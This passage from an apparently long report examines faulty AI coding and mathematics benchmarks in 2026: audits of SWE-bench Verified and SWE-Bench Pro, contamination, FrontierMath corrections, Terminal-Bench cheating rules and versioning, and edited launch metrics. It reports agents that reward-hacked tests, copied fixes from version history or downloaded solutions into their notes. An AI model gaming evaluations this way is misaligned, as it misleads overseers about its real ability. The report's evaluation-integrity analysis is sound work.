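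High precision in a test may not carry over to ordinary runs, because precision depends on how common cheating is. HackDetect flagged 29 of the 38 runs that copied a source (76%) and wrongly flagged two of the 12 honest ones. At those rates, an audit of 1,000 runs, 50 of which involved cheating, would flag about 38 cheating runs and 158 honest ones, so only about one flag in five would be correct. Twelve runs are too few to estimate reliably how often HackDetect flags honest runs, and it made no mistakes on 21 runs from another benchmark. But the example shows why someone should check a flagged run before a leaderboard's maintainers act on it.

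The judge that Harbor tested did better. With its error rates, about four in five accusations would be correct in the same situation. That estimate may be too high for other benchmarks, because all the test runs came from Terminal-Bench 2.

People do not always agree on the right answer either. Two Scale AI researchers independently labelled each of 39 runs as legitimate, undeserved or a deliberate violation, and disagreed on eight. Luo and colleagues report that their automated judges matched all 31 labels the two had agreed on. This is encouraging, but it leaves out the eight disputed runs, which are the hardest cases. A judge that was wrong 9% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting all 31 right.

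A cheaper audit can be much less reliable. Yao and colleagues ran the full TestJack audit on a few solutions per task and applied the resulting tests to all the others. This cut the cost by 85% and found 72% of the failures that the full audit found. But the full audit confirmed only 49% of the cheaper version's rejections. The researchers mainly blame unclear instructions. A test based on one model's mistake could penalise other models for a reasonable reading of the same task.

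An auditor can also have high precision and still miss most faults. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) planted defects in the simulated tools that agents use during tests. Their checker raised 25 flags on these defects with no false positives, although it flagged two of five control cases. It missed most of the planted defects, usually because none of its trial inputs triggered the defect, even though its rules covered it.

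ABA missed faults too. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues identified 21 separate issues in the repairs that Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers had proposed themselves, and found that ABA had fully caught 14. It missed, for example, leftover files that let agents cheat on a task. A benchmark that passes an automated audit may therefore still have serious flaws.

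## February to September 2026: SWE-bench and FrontierMath are retired or repaired

Publishing a list of a benchmark's faults doesn't change its scores until the people who own or use the benchmark act on it. In 2026 they acted on three of the best-known benchmarks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July. Scale AI, which owns SWE-Bench Pro, released a revised version in September. Epoch AI corrected its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, in June.

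### OpenAI drops SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was already a repaired benchmark. Some tests in the original SWE-bench rejected correct patches, so OpenAI had engineers screen 1,699 of its problems, with three judging each one. In August 2024, OpenAI described the 500 problems in the new set as "verified to be non-problematic". It also published the engineers' judgements, so anyone could see why a problem had been kept or dropped.

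By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, and published its answer on 23 February in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

The company had run its o3 model 64 times on the benchmark and picked out 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

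| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation that the task never specifies | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check extra features that the task never mentions | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

One task came from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. Its hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report doesn't mention. A model that fixes the bug but gives its function a different name fails because the tests crash before checking the fix. Another task came from a mathematics library whose programmers had fixed three problems in a single change. The task description covers only one of these problems, but the tests check all three.

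The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it selected because o3 did not solve them consistently. The other 362 tasks could have a much lower rate of overly strict tests, since o3 passed them reliably. They could also have more tests that accept incomplete repairs, which an audit of failures tends to miss. The audit therefore shows that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or about 16%, were faulty, but it does not establish an error rate for the full benchmark.

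### Signs that models had seen the answers

OpenAI's second complaint was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new setting that the instructions did not specify, called `edit_only`, in Django, a library for building websites. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. The model may have learned this from Django's public release notes without seeing the benchmark, but the knowledge still helped it pass a test that an equally skilled programmer without it would probably have failed.

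OpenAI then looked for memorised answers more systematically. It gave GPT-5 the description, reference patch and tests for each task, and had it question three other models over 15 turns, adjusting its approach according to what worked. A judge model rated how much task-specific detail the answers contained. Because GPT-5 had the solution, its questions might have revealed it, so a second judge checked the strongest cases for such leaks.

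All three models recalled some tasks closely:

- GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact repair from a short piece of the task description.
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word.
- Google's Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identification number and recited details of both the description and the repair.

These examples are strong evidence that the models had been trained on some of the tasks. They do not show how much contamination raised any model's score, because OpenAI did not publish the number of affected tasks or a comparison of scores with and without them. The 31 nearly impossible tasks that one model passed give a rough sense of scale for that model, since they are worth 6.2 points on a 500-task test.

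Contamination may also have hidden some of the harm done by broken tasks. If all 82 faulty tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 83.6%. Morph, which sells coding tools and compiles published scores, lists a score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, reported by Anthropic. A model with that score on all 500 tasks fails only 25, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. It could have guessed the missing requirements from the surrounding code, remembered them or found a loophole, but the score alone is not enough to tell which.

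OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. It had also found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, but less often than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory. OpenAI acknowledged that SWE-Bench Pro was imperfect but recommended it until something better was available.

### The replacement fails its own audit

SWE-Bench Pro uses larger tasks than SWE-bench Verified. The average reference repair changes 107 lines across four files, according to Scale Labs' official benchmark page, *SWE-Bench Pro*. Developers usually report scores on 731 public tasks. Scale AI also has 858 unpublished tasks and 276 from start-ups' private code. It took the public tasks from projects whose licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share the code, hoping to discourage companies from training on them. Human experts also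 rewrote the task descriptions and added lists of requirements to prevent the kind of unfair test that OpenAI had found in SWE-bench Verified.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also moved to SWE-Bench Pro, adding it to its public dashboard as developers left SWE-bench Verified. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* said the benchmark would give "a clearer signal of advanced coding capabilities".

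*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI's recommendation, reported a check of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from Claude. The most common problem was lenient tests. One task was to let people register on a website without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. In another task, the original programmers had written an "is not one of" filter that did the same thing as "is one of". They later fixed the bug, but the benchmark had copied the earlier tests, so a model had to reproduce the bug to pass.

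OpenAI's own audit followed on 8 July. An automated filter read each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In the first review, coding agents investigated each task several times, running the tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the second, five engineers examined each task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI's headline estimate of about 30% lies between the two results.

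| Type of fault | What goes wrong | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Tests reject correct solutions over details the instructions never gave | Down |
| Underspecified instructions | Tests enforce requirements that nobody could reasonably infer | Down |
| Low-coverage tests | Tests check too little, so incomplete work passes | Up |
| Misleading instructions | Instructions contradict the tests or point to the wrong behaviour | Down |

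In one task, the model had to write out entries from a book's table of contents. The instructions specified every character of the format and showed one space before a vertical bar. The hidden tests required two, so a model that followed the instructions exactly would fail.

The true share of broken tasks could be higher than 30%, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. It could also be lower, because the engineers knew that every task they reviewed had been flagged, and "not broken" was never their most common label for a task. Including some unflagged tasks without telling the engineers would have shown how often they found fault with a sound one.

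The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. Engineers named these the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. The filter examined failed attempts closely, so it may have missed tasks where bad solutions passed. The LessWrong check, which used a random sample, found low-coverage tests more often than any other fault. When Yao and colleagues added tests to catch incomplete repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on SWE-Bench Pro fell by 15 points. OpenAI's figure is therefore little help in judging whether published scores were too high or too low overall.

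A model can score well above 70% even if 30% of the tasks are broken, because tests with low coverage are easy to pass and some agents had found the reference fix in the version history.

OpenAI ended its report by stating, "we retract our earlier recommendation to adopt SWE-Bench Pro." It named no successor and asked for new benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically to test models. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) criticises OpenAI for publishing the conclusions of both audits without its label for each task. Without those labels, other evaluators cannot remove the same tasks from their own results or dispute individual decisions. OpenAI had released this kind of information when it created SWE-bench Verified.

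### Was the timing convenient?

Some people suspected that OpenAI had turned against SWE-Bench Pro because its own model had fallen behind. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, relayed comments from X pointing out that xAI's Grok 4.5 had just overtaken OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the benchmark. Morph lists the developers' own scores as 64.7% for Grok 4.5 and 58.6% for GPT-5.5. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol the same week as the retraction. Morph lists that model at 64.6%, just behind Grok 4.5.

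Grok's score is unlikely to have prompted the audit, although the timing is suspicious. Five engineers each reviewed 286 tasks, and those 1,430 reviews would have been hard to organise and complete in a few days. OpenAI had also expressed doubts months earlier. According to Ganhotra, when it launched GPT-5.5 in April, it attached a note to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score saying that AI developers had seen evidence of memorisation. Grok 4.5 was also not the first rival to outscore OpenAI. The retraction gives a top score of 80.3%, more than 20 points above GPT-5.5.

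Other evaluators had independently reached similar conclusions. A commenter on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* had audited the whole benchmark and judged 15–24% of its tasks unsolvable. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor Index*, which selects tasks from many benchmarks, describes SWE-Bench Pro graders that fail correct solutions over log-message formats the instructions don't specify.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, had dropped the benchmark from its Coding Agent Index in mid-June, about three weeks before OpenAI's retraction. It did so because some models had copied solutions from the version history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The firm replaced it with DeepSWE, a test from the company Datacurve. The change raised OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.5, from 65 points to 76, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with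 Opus 4.8 at 73. Claude Code with Fable 5 took first place with 77.

Datacurve also had a commercial interest, because in May it had published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro alongside the launch of its own competing benchmark. Datacurve reported that SWE-Bench Pro's graders accepted 8.5% of incorrect solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones. Morph says Scale AI has not confirmed these figures.

A company's motive may explain when it publishes an audit, but it doesn't change the facts about a test, such as whether it requires one space or two. The greater risk is that developers will look hardest for faults in the benchmarks on which they do badly. Their corrections would then tend to favour them even if every fault they report is real. Publishing a label for every task would let rivals check for this.

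### Scale AI's revised version

Scale AI released SWE-Bench Pro V2 on 22 September, eleven weeks after OpenAI's retraction. Morph, citing the project's documentation, reports that the new version contains 642 validated public tasks, 89 fewer than before. Agents now work offline, so they cannot look up solutions, and the harness grades their patches in a fresh environment. V2 also has a harder subset of 51 tasks.

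The reduction is much smaller than the number of tasks OpenAI had judged broken. If Scale AI added no new tasks, at least 111 of the 200 tasks flagged in the agent review and at least 160 of the 249 flagged by the engineers are still in the set. Scale AI may have repaired them or considered them sound. Outsiders cannot easily find out because OpenAI never identified the tasks.

Scale AI says that the reference patches pass all 642 tasks. This confirms that the environments work and that each task has at least one accepted solution. But this check can't detect overly strict tests, because those tests were written to fit the reference patches. The task with the extra space would pass, since the original programmers' code produces two spaces.

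The public leaderboard was still unchanged when Morph checked on 24 October, a month after the revision's release. Scale Labs' page describes a public set of 731 tasks and mentions neither V2 nor OpenAI's audit. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was in first place with 61.5%. Anyone who downloaded the benchmark without specifying a version, however, received the revised set of 642 tasks. A score published that autumn might therefore refer to either set. For example, one Morph table lists Anthropic's 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released on the same day as V2, alongside scores from before the revision.

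### Epoch AI corrects FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems that mostly take a specialist hours or days to solve. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 contains research-level problems. A model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits an answer, which software compares with the answer key. The answers are usually large numbers or complicated expressions, so a model has almost no chance of guessing one.

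When Epoch AI first released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. In October 2025, Epoch AI wrote in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) that it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, but assumed 10% to be cautious.

On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, far more than the earlier figure. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were right and promised new scores once people had checked them. The notice worked like a journal's expression of concern, warning readers about the old scores a month before a correction was ready.

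Epoch AI published version 2 on 12 June. The changes below come from its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, and the original totals and percentages are calculated from those changes.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining | Share corrected or removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

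The share of faulty problems was six times the original estimate. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems, but checking an answer can take nearly as long as solving the problem, and few people are qualified to do it. The test was designed to be too hard for AI models, but they had become good enough at mathematics to help find its errors.

Errors in an answer key usually lower scores, so FrontierMath's old scores were probably too low. According to Tech Jack Solutions, a technology news site, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 52% on Tiers 1–3 and 40% on Tier 4 shortly before the correction. If the model got no credit on any faulty problem, it solved about 91% of the sound problems in Tiers 1–3 and 65% in Tier 4. These are upper limits, since some of the corrected errors may not have affected its results.

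The correction probably changed the models' scores more than their ranking. In October 2025 Epoch AI had grouped its past runs into six sets, mostly by model. Of the 165 problems that at least one model had solved, 140 had been solved in two or more sets. Strong models evidently tend to solve the same problems, so a corrected answer key should raise their scores together, much as it did with the wrong MMLU keys that Yue and Vance found. The ranking could change more easily on Tier 4, where only 41 problems remain private after the correction, so each is worth 2.4 percentage points.

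### How the errors affected a forecast

The faulty problems also weaken Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of what models could achieve. Epoch AI had run GPT-5 on the benchmark 32 times and counted how many problems it solved at least once. The share rose from 29% with one run to 46% with 32, but each doubling of runs added less than the one before. After adding results from other models, Epoch AI found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. It guessed that even unlimited attempts would not take those models past 70%. Allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, it concluded that about 20% were probably beyond them.

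That subtraction no longer works, because 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 were later corrected or removed. About 57% of the original problems were sound, which is also the share that models had solved at least once. The match must be partly coincidence, because otherwise models would have solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones. But it suggests that wrong answer keys caused much of the apparent plateau. Epoch AI had also tried ten of the unsolved problems another 100 times each without success and took this as a sign of difficulty, but wrong answer keys would have produced the same result.

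The same article shows how to report a smaller error well. Epoch AI had meant to run GPT-5 at the high reasoning setting, but a bug in its software used the medium setting instead. Epoch AI explained the mistake in a note, gave corrected scores of 27% for high and 25% for medium, and argued that the difference would not change the conclusions.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI discloses on FrontierMath's page that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. A developer that can study a test's problems has an advantage over its rivals, even if it never trains on the problems. It might also notice wrong answers in the test before anyone else does.

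Neither possibility is evidence that OpenAI influenced the correction. Higher scores would also benefit Anthropic, Google and any other developer whose models had solved problems with a wrong answer key. But outsiders cannot check most of the repairs, because only 12 of the problems are public. Keeping the rest private prevents contamination but also rules out the kind of independent check that exposed the lenient tests in SWE-Bench Pro. Epoch AI's changelog gives the number of problems corrected and removed in each part of the benchmark but does not describe the errors. OpenAI and Scale AI disclosed even less about individual changes.

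### Retiring a benchmark compared with repairing it

| Response | What happens to old scores | What happens to the trend line |
|---|---|---|
| Retire the benchmark | They stay on record without correction | It ends for evaluators who stop, while others may extend it |
| Keep it with a warning | They stay on record, marked as doubtful | It continues, with known faults |
| Repair it as a new version | They remain valid only as scores on the old version | It breaks unless someone regrades or reruns older models |

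OpenAI could quickly stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, without consulting the benchmark's maintainers or recalculating any results, but it could not make other developers stop. They kept publishing scores after February, and Morph's list shows a best result of 95.0%, well above the 80.9% that OpenAI had considered a plateau. A forecaster who stopped collecting scores in February would see progress levelling off and miss the rapid rise that followed, some of which may be due to contamination.

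Epoch AI keeps its SWE-bench Verified results online with the label "Flawed" and runs the 484 tasks that work on its own systems. Readers can still compare old and new models, and can see from the label that they shouldn't treat the scores as precise. However, Epoch AI upgraded its agent software considerably in February 2026, so the series has a break at that point.

Evaluators who move to a replacement benchmark cannot join the old trend line to the new one, because no single adjustment converts one scale into the other. Claude Fable 5 scored 15 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 26 points lower.

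Repairing a benchmark keeps its subject and most of its tasks the same, but it still makes old scores hard to compare with new ones. GPT-5.4 scored 59.1% on the original SWE-Bench Pro, or about 432 of 731 tasks. If V2 had only removed 89 tasks and left the rest unchanged, the model's score could have been anywhere from 53% to 67%, depending on how many of the removed tasks it had passed. Regrading the model's stored attempts would show the exact score.

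To correct an earlier FrontierMath score, evaluators need to regrade answers to problems that had a wrong answer key and rerun the model on any problems that Epoch AI reworded. Epoch AI kept version 1 available, so researchers can run a new model on both versions and measure how much of a rise in scores comes from the corrections.

Changes in test conditions can distort a benchmark's trend even when its tasks stay the same. According to OpenAI's July report, the best SWE-Bench Pro score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The first figure matches the one Scale Labs originally published for GPT-5. Scale AI later raised the limits on agents' spending and steps, and its *SWE-bench_Pro-os* records new results without the spending cap on 3 October. On the current leaderboard, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 41.8%. Up to 18.5 points of the apparent 57-point gain may therefore come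 from looser limits, and removing every broken task would not correct that part.

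## Version numbers, leaderboard rules and correction notices in 2026

In 2025, test conditions also caused a dispute over scores on Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark. Its maintainers have since published detailed rules for when an old score still counts.

### A dispute over time limits

In early September 2025, the company OpenBlock Labs submitted results that would have put its agent, OB-1, at the top of the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. The maintainers noticed that OpenBlock had given the agent 30 minutes for every task, when most tasks allowed five. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), the change lengthened the limit on 75 tasks, shortened it on three and left two unchanged.

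The maintainers believed OpenBlock had made an honest mistake. They replaced the score with a footnote, asked for a new run, clarified the limits in their documentation and drew up a checklist for approving submissions. A day after the announcement, OpenBlock had resubmitted and OB-1 was back in first place. The extra time evidently hadn't decided the ranking, but readers can't tell how much it had helped because the notice omits both the old score and the new one.

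### The 2026 rules on cheating

In 2026 the maintainers introduced stricter rules for version 2.0 of the benchmark. Submitters must provide the trajectory of every passing attempt, and a judge model checks them all. Any attempt that passed by reward hacking scores zero. If the submitter cheated, the maintainers immediately remove the whole entry and decide case by case whether the organisation may submit again. Submitters can challenge the judge's findings, and the maintainers promised to release the judge so that companies could check their own runs before submitting.

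The maintainers listed four incidents as examples. The submitters' explanations below are as Terminal-Bench reported them.

| Agent and company | What happened | Submitter's account | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OB-1, OpenBlock | Changed the time limits | Did not know this was cheating | Resubmitted with the correct limits |
| OB-1, OpenBlock | Stored encrypted solutions inside the agent's program | Apologised publicly | Removed |
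| Pilot, QuantFlow | Uploaded each task's test folder with the agent | An accident while adapting its internal testing code | Removed and invited to resubmit |
| ForgeCode | The agent downloaded solutions into its own notes file | None reported | Affected attempts scored zero |

The list puts all four under "cheating", including the time limits that the maintainers had earlier called a good-faith mistake. Their definition does not require bad intent, but most readers will take "cheating" to mean dishonesty. A more neutral term such as "invalid submission" would avoid that.

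ForgeCode's penalty fits reward hacking better than cheating by the submitter, because the agent found the solutions online during the test. Scoring those attempts at zero is simple but may understate what the model can do. When Cursor removed the shortcuts from SWE-Bench Pro and reran the models, the models still solved many of the same tasks.

The rules also focus on scores that are too high. Submitters have to provide trajectories only for passing attempts, so the judge cannot find a correct solution that a faulty test rejected.

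### Version 2.1 repairs 28 tasks

Terminal-Bench 2.1, released on 6 May 2026, mainly fixed faults that made tasks too hard. The maintainers repaired 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, many after reports from users. Z.AI, a Chinese model developer, had produced its own corrected version, which contributed to 11 of the repairs.

Nine tasks relied on online software or data that had changed since the maintainers built the benchmark. Another eight did not allow enough time, memory or other resources for at least one valid solution. In the remaining tasks, the instructions did not match the tests. One task's instructions specified a PostgreSQL database query, but its tests checked for the output of a different system, Spark SQL.

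Most agent-model combinations that the maintainers tested scored higher on the new version. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that the largest gain was 12.1 points, for Anthropic's Claude Code agent with Claude Opus 4.6. That equals about 11 more passes on 89 tasks and is well above the run-to-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. After the repairs, at least one model could solve every task.

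The nine outdated tasks also show that a benchmark can change without anyone editing it. Two companies that used version 2.0 six months apart may have run slightly different tests, though both would report a score on "Terminal-Bench 2.0". A published score should therefore include the run date as well as the version.

### What each number in a version means

With version 4.0, the maintainers adopted a numbering system modelled on a software versioning scheme. Each version has three numbers, and users can tell what to do with old scores from which one goes up.

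| Number that goes up | What to do | Changes that require it |
|---|---|---|
| First, such as 4.0.0 to 5.0.0 | Rerun the models | New tasks, reworded instructions, or different data, tools, time or memory |
| Second, such as 4.0.0 to 4.1.0 | Regrade stored attempts | Relaxing a grader that is too strict, closing a loophole or adjusting a judge model |
| Third, such as 4.0.0 to 4.0.1 | Reuse the old scores | Updating documentation, repairing an unreliable reference solution or fixing the version of software that a task downloads |

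Suppose an invented model passes 60 of 100 tasks on version 4.0.0. The maintainers then make three updates:

- **Version 4.0.1 (reuse).** They repair a reference solution that sometimes crashed. The model never sees this solution and the grader doesn't use it to mark attempts, so the 60% score stands.
- **Version 4.1.0 (regrade).** They relax tests that demanded the exact wording of an error message, and close a loophole that let an empty function pass. When they apply the new tests to the stored attempts, two failures become passes and one pass becomes a failure. The score is now 61%.
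- **Version 5.0.0 (rerun).** They rewrite the instructions for five tasks and double the memory for all of them. The stored attempts no longer count, because the model made them under different conditions. In a new run it scores 66%.

The rise from 60% to 61% comes entirely from the grader. The further rise to 66% could come from clearer instructions, more memory or chance, and one new run can't separate these causes.

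The maintainers called the new version 4.0 rather than 3.1 because it required a rerun. Terminal-Bench reports that they set an eight-hour limit for every task, repaired 19 tasks and removed eight. They removed two because current models always solved them, two because models refused to attempt them, two because solutions were public and two because of unresolved quality or compatibility problems. By the same rule, version 2.1 should have been 3.0, since it changed both instructions and resources.

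Removing tasks can change a score. If a hypothetical model passed 60 of 100 tasks, removing two that it always solved would lower its score from 60% to 59.2% (58/98), while removing two that it refused to attempt would raise it to 61.2% (60/98). If removals were the only change, evaluators could recalculate old scores without rerunning the models.

To regrade failures after relaxing a strict test, the maintainers need the files the agent produced in its failed attempts, and a log of its commands may not be enough to reconstruct them. If the maintainers close a loophole instead, a regrade turns each pass that used it into a failure, but only a rerun can show whether the model would have solved the task without it.

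Reusing scores can also be wrong. Earlier attempts remain valid if the maintainers pin a software version before it changes, but if an update has already broken the task, some of the old failures may be false.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.AI, SpaceX AI and the Laude Institute help pay for Terminal-Bench's leaderboard runs through grants. The first four develop AI models, so they have a commercial interest in the results. The maintainers limit this concern by publishing how they assessed each reported fault and reviewed each repair.

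### Labels and changelogs at Epoch AI

Epoch AI uses a similar three-part version number and the "Flawed" label for its own runs of SWE-bench Verified. Its changelog lists dated changes and their expected effect on scores. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI moved to version 2.0.0 after a major upgrade to its agent software, test environments and token limits, which cap how much text a model can read and write. It reran key models, whose scores rose significantly, and removed the older results from its default graph.

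The next three entries describe smaller changes that Epoch AI did not expect to affect existing scores. One fixed a bug in counting the text that Google's models produced while reasoning. Epoch AI explains that the changes in that update did not apply to any model it had already tested. Readers therefore know they can keep using the old numbers, as they do when Cochrane notes that a retracted study makes no difference to a review.

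Epoch AI also estimates how scores are affected by leaving out 16 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which do not run reliably on its systems. Excluding them would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on another leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. The exclusion could change a model's score by at most 3.2 points, if the model solved every other task and none of these 16.

The changelog is less helpful about the February upgrade because the entry omits each model's old and new scores. Epoch AI's page still cites its earlier estimate that 5–10% of the benchmark's tasks contain errors. OpenAI's audit that month found serious faults in at least 16%, although the two organisations may have defined errors differently.

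### Verification on Hugging Face

The website Hugging Face builds leaderboards from results files that users upload. A model's developer usually supplies the score, and Hugging Face does not run the test. A result can be marked "verified" only if the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's computers with approved software, which produces a cryptographic proof.

Almost nobody seems to use this option. *Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face* (Blanco, 2026) reports that VIDRAFT, the company behind the FINAL-Bench model, checked 1,108 results on 44 official leaderboards in October 2026 and found that none had the mark. Sixteen of the 44 first-place results also had no notes on how they were measured.

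VIDRAFT has an interest in these rankings because its own model led 11 of them, but the count included its unverified results. The model's score on one mathematics test shows why notes are useful. The leaderboard listed 100%, which is correct for the most common answer from 16 attempts, while the model's average accuracy was 98.75%.

A verified mark would confirm that a run took place under known conditions, but a verified score could still need correcting if the answer key was wrong or a task was broken.

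### No leaderboard without an audit trail

Ganhotra, who criticised OpenAI for withholding its task labels, proposes a broader rule in the same article: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Ganhotra says each score should come with an account of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details its tests require, what they did to limit leakage and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is more reliable than the rest, the publisher should report a second score for that part.

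Ganhotra would apply the rule to companies' internal benchmarks too. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, for example, it reported 73.1% on a private coding test without explaining what the test contained or how anyone had checked it.

Human review would be the main expense. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro involved 1,430 reviews by engineers. Even at half an hour each, they would have taken 715 hours, or about 18 working weeks for one person. Small academic teams may struggle to pay for that, and a strict rule could leave only benchmarks with wealthy sponsors.

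Publishing the unstated requirements could also weaken a test, because developers could train their models to meet them. For a private benchmark such as FrontierMath, detailed labels might reveal the problems themselves. Its maintainers could instead give an outside auditor access and publish only the number and type of faults.

Other parts of the proposal take little work. Once an auditor has labelled the tasks in a public benchmark, every evaluator can use the same labels, and calculating a second score from stored results takes almost no effort. But the audit trail that Ganhotra describes would not record how a published score had changed, so readers would also need a changelog.

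### OpenAI edits its GPT-6 Astra announcement

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It published the web page shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, took it down, and put it back later that afternoon with different figures. In the *Fortune* article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared copies from an internet archive and found that five metrics had changed. The last column below comes from a copy of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* dated 5 September.

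| Figure | 3 September, 2:23 p.m. | 3 September, about 5:20 p.m. | 4 September | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, recent software flaws exploited | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |

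All five figures returned to their original values. While the edits were in place, some made Astra look better. Its score on FrontierMath Tier 4 stayed at 97.6%, but its lead over Anthropic's Fable 5.1 grew from about 10 points to 20. However, the higher result for Sol on the hacking test narrowed Astra's lead there.

The changes on FrontierMath look smaller when counted in problems. Every score in the table matches a whole number of correct answers on the 41 private problems in version 2 of Tier 4. Fable 5.1 went from 36 correct to 32, then 34, then back to 36, while Astra stayed at 40. Separate runs of the same model could produce differences of this size.

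OpenAI gave *Fortune* a similar explanation. It said most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, scaffold and run, and that it had made fixes so the numbers reflected its best estimate of the performance available to users. It also said it had taken the page down for an unrelated reason it could not disclose.

Random variation can explain why OpenAI had several scores to choose from, but not why it replaced one with another and then switched back. According to the final page, OpenAI reports each model's best score at any reasoning setting. It may have been trying to apply that rule consistently, but it did not explain the individual changes to the FrontierMath results or the hallucination rate. Outsiders cannot check the hallucination rate because it comes from an internal benchmark.

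OpenAI was more open about Sol's result on the hacking test. It explains in a footnote that the 5.5% score resulted from the benchmark's 300-turn limit and that the model reached 11.5% under looser limits, so readers can choose the figure that suits their purpose. But the footnote is undated and does not mention that the table had briefly shown 11.5%.

The Japanese and English versions of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gave different FrontierMath Tier 4 scores for the older Claude Fable 5. The English page gave 87.8% on 5 September, while a copy of the Japanese page from 10 September gives 90.2%. The difference is one problem, and neither page explains it.

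### Two correct scores on ARC-AGI-3

Before the launch, OpenAI also changed Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.9% on the published page. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an agent must work out the rules and goals for itself. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created it, reported both scores, 98.6% at Astra's maximum reasoning setting and 99.9% at a lower one.

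Those results came from a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. This harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. The foundation also has a standard harness, which gives every developer's model the same simple interface and lets the model choose which notes to keep. Astra's best score with the standard harness was 62.7%.

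ARC Prize defends both methods in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, arguing that the standard harness allows a fair comparison between developers, while the other shows what a model can do with its developer's tools. The harness affected Astra's score far more than the reasoning setting did. With OpenAI's features, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning turned off.

Astra's scores of 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on a different one don't need correcting, but comparing them with other models' scores can be wrong. OpenAI's table put the 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Sol's score came from the standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW, which published the article, had repeated the comparison. On the standard harness, Astra led Sol by 55 points, not 92.

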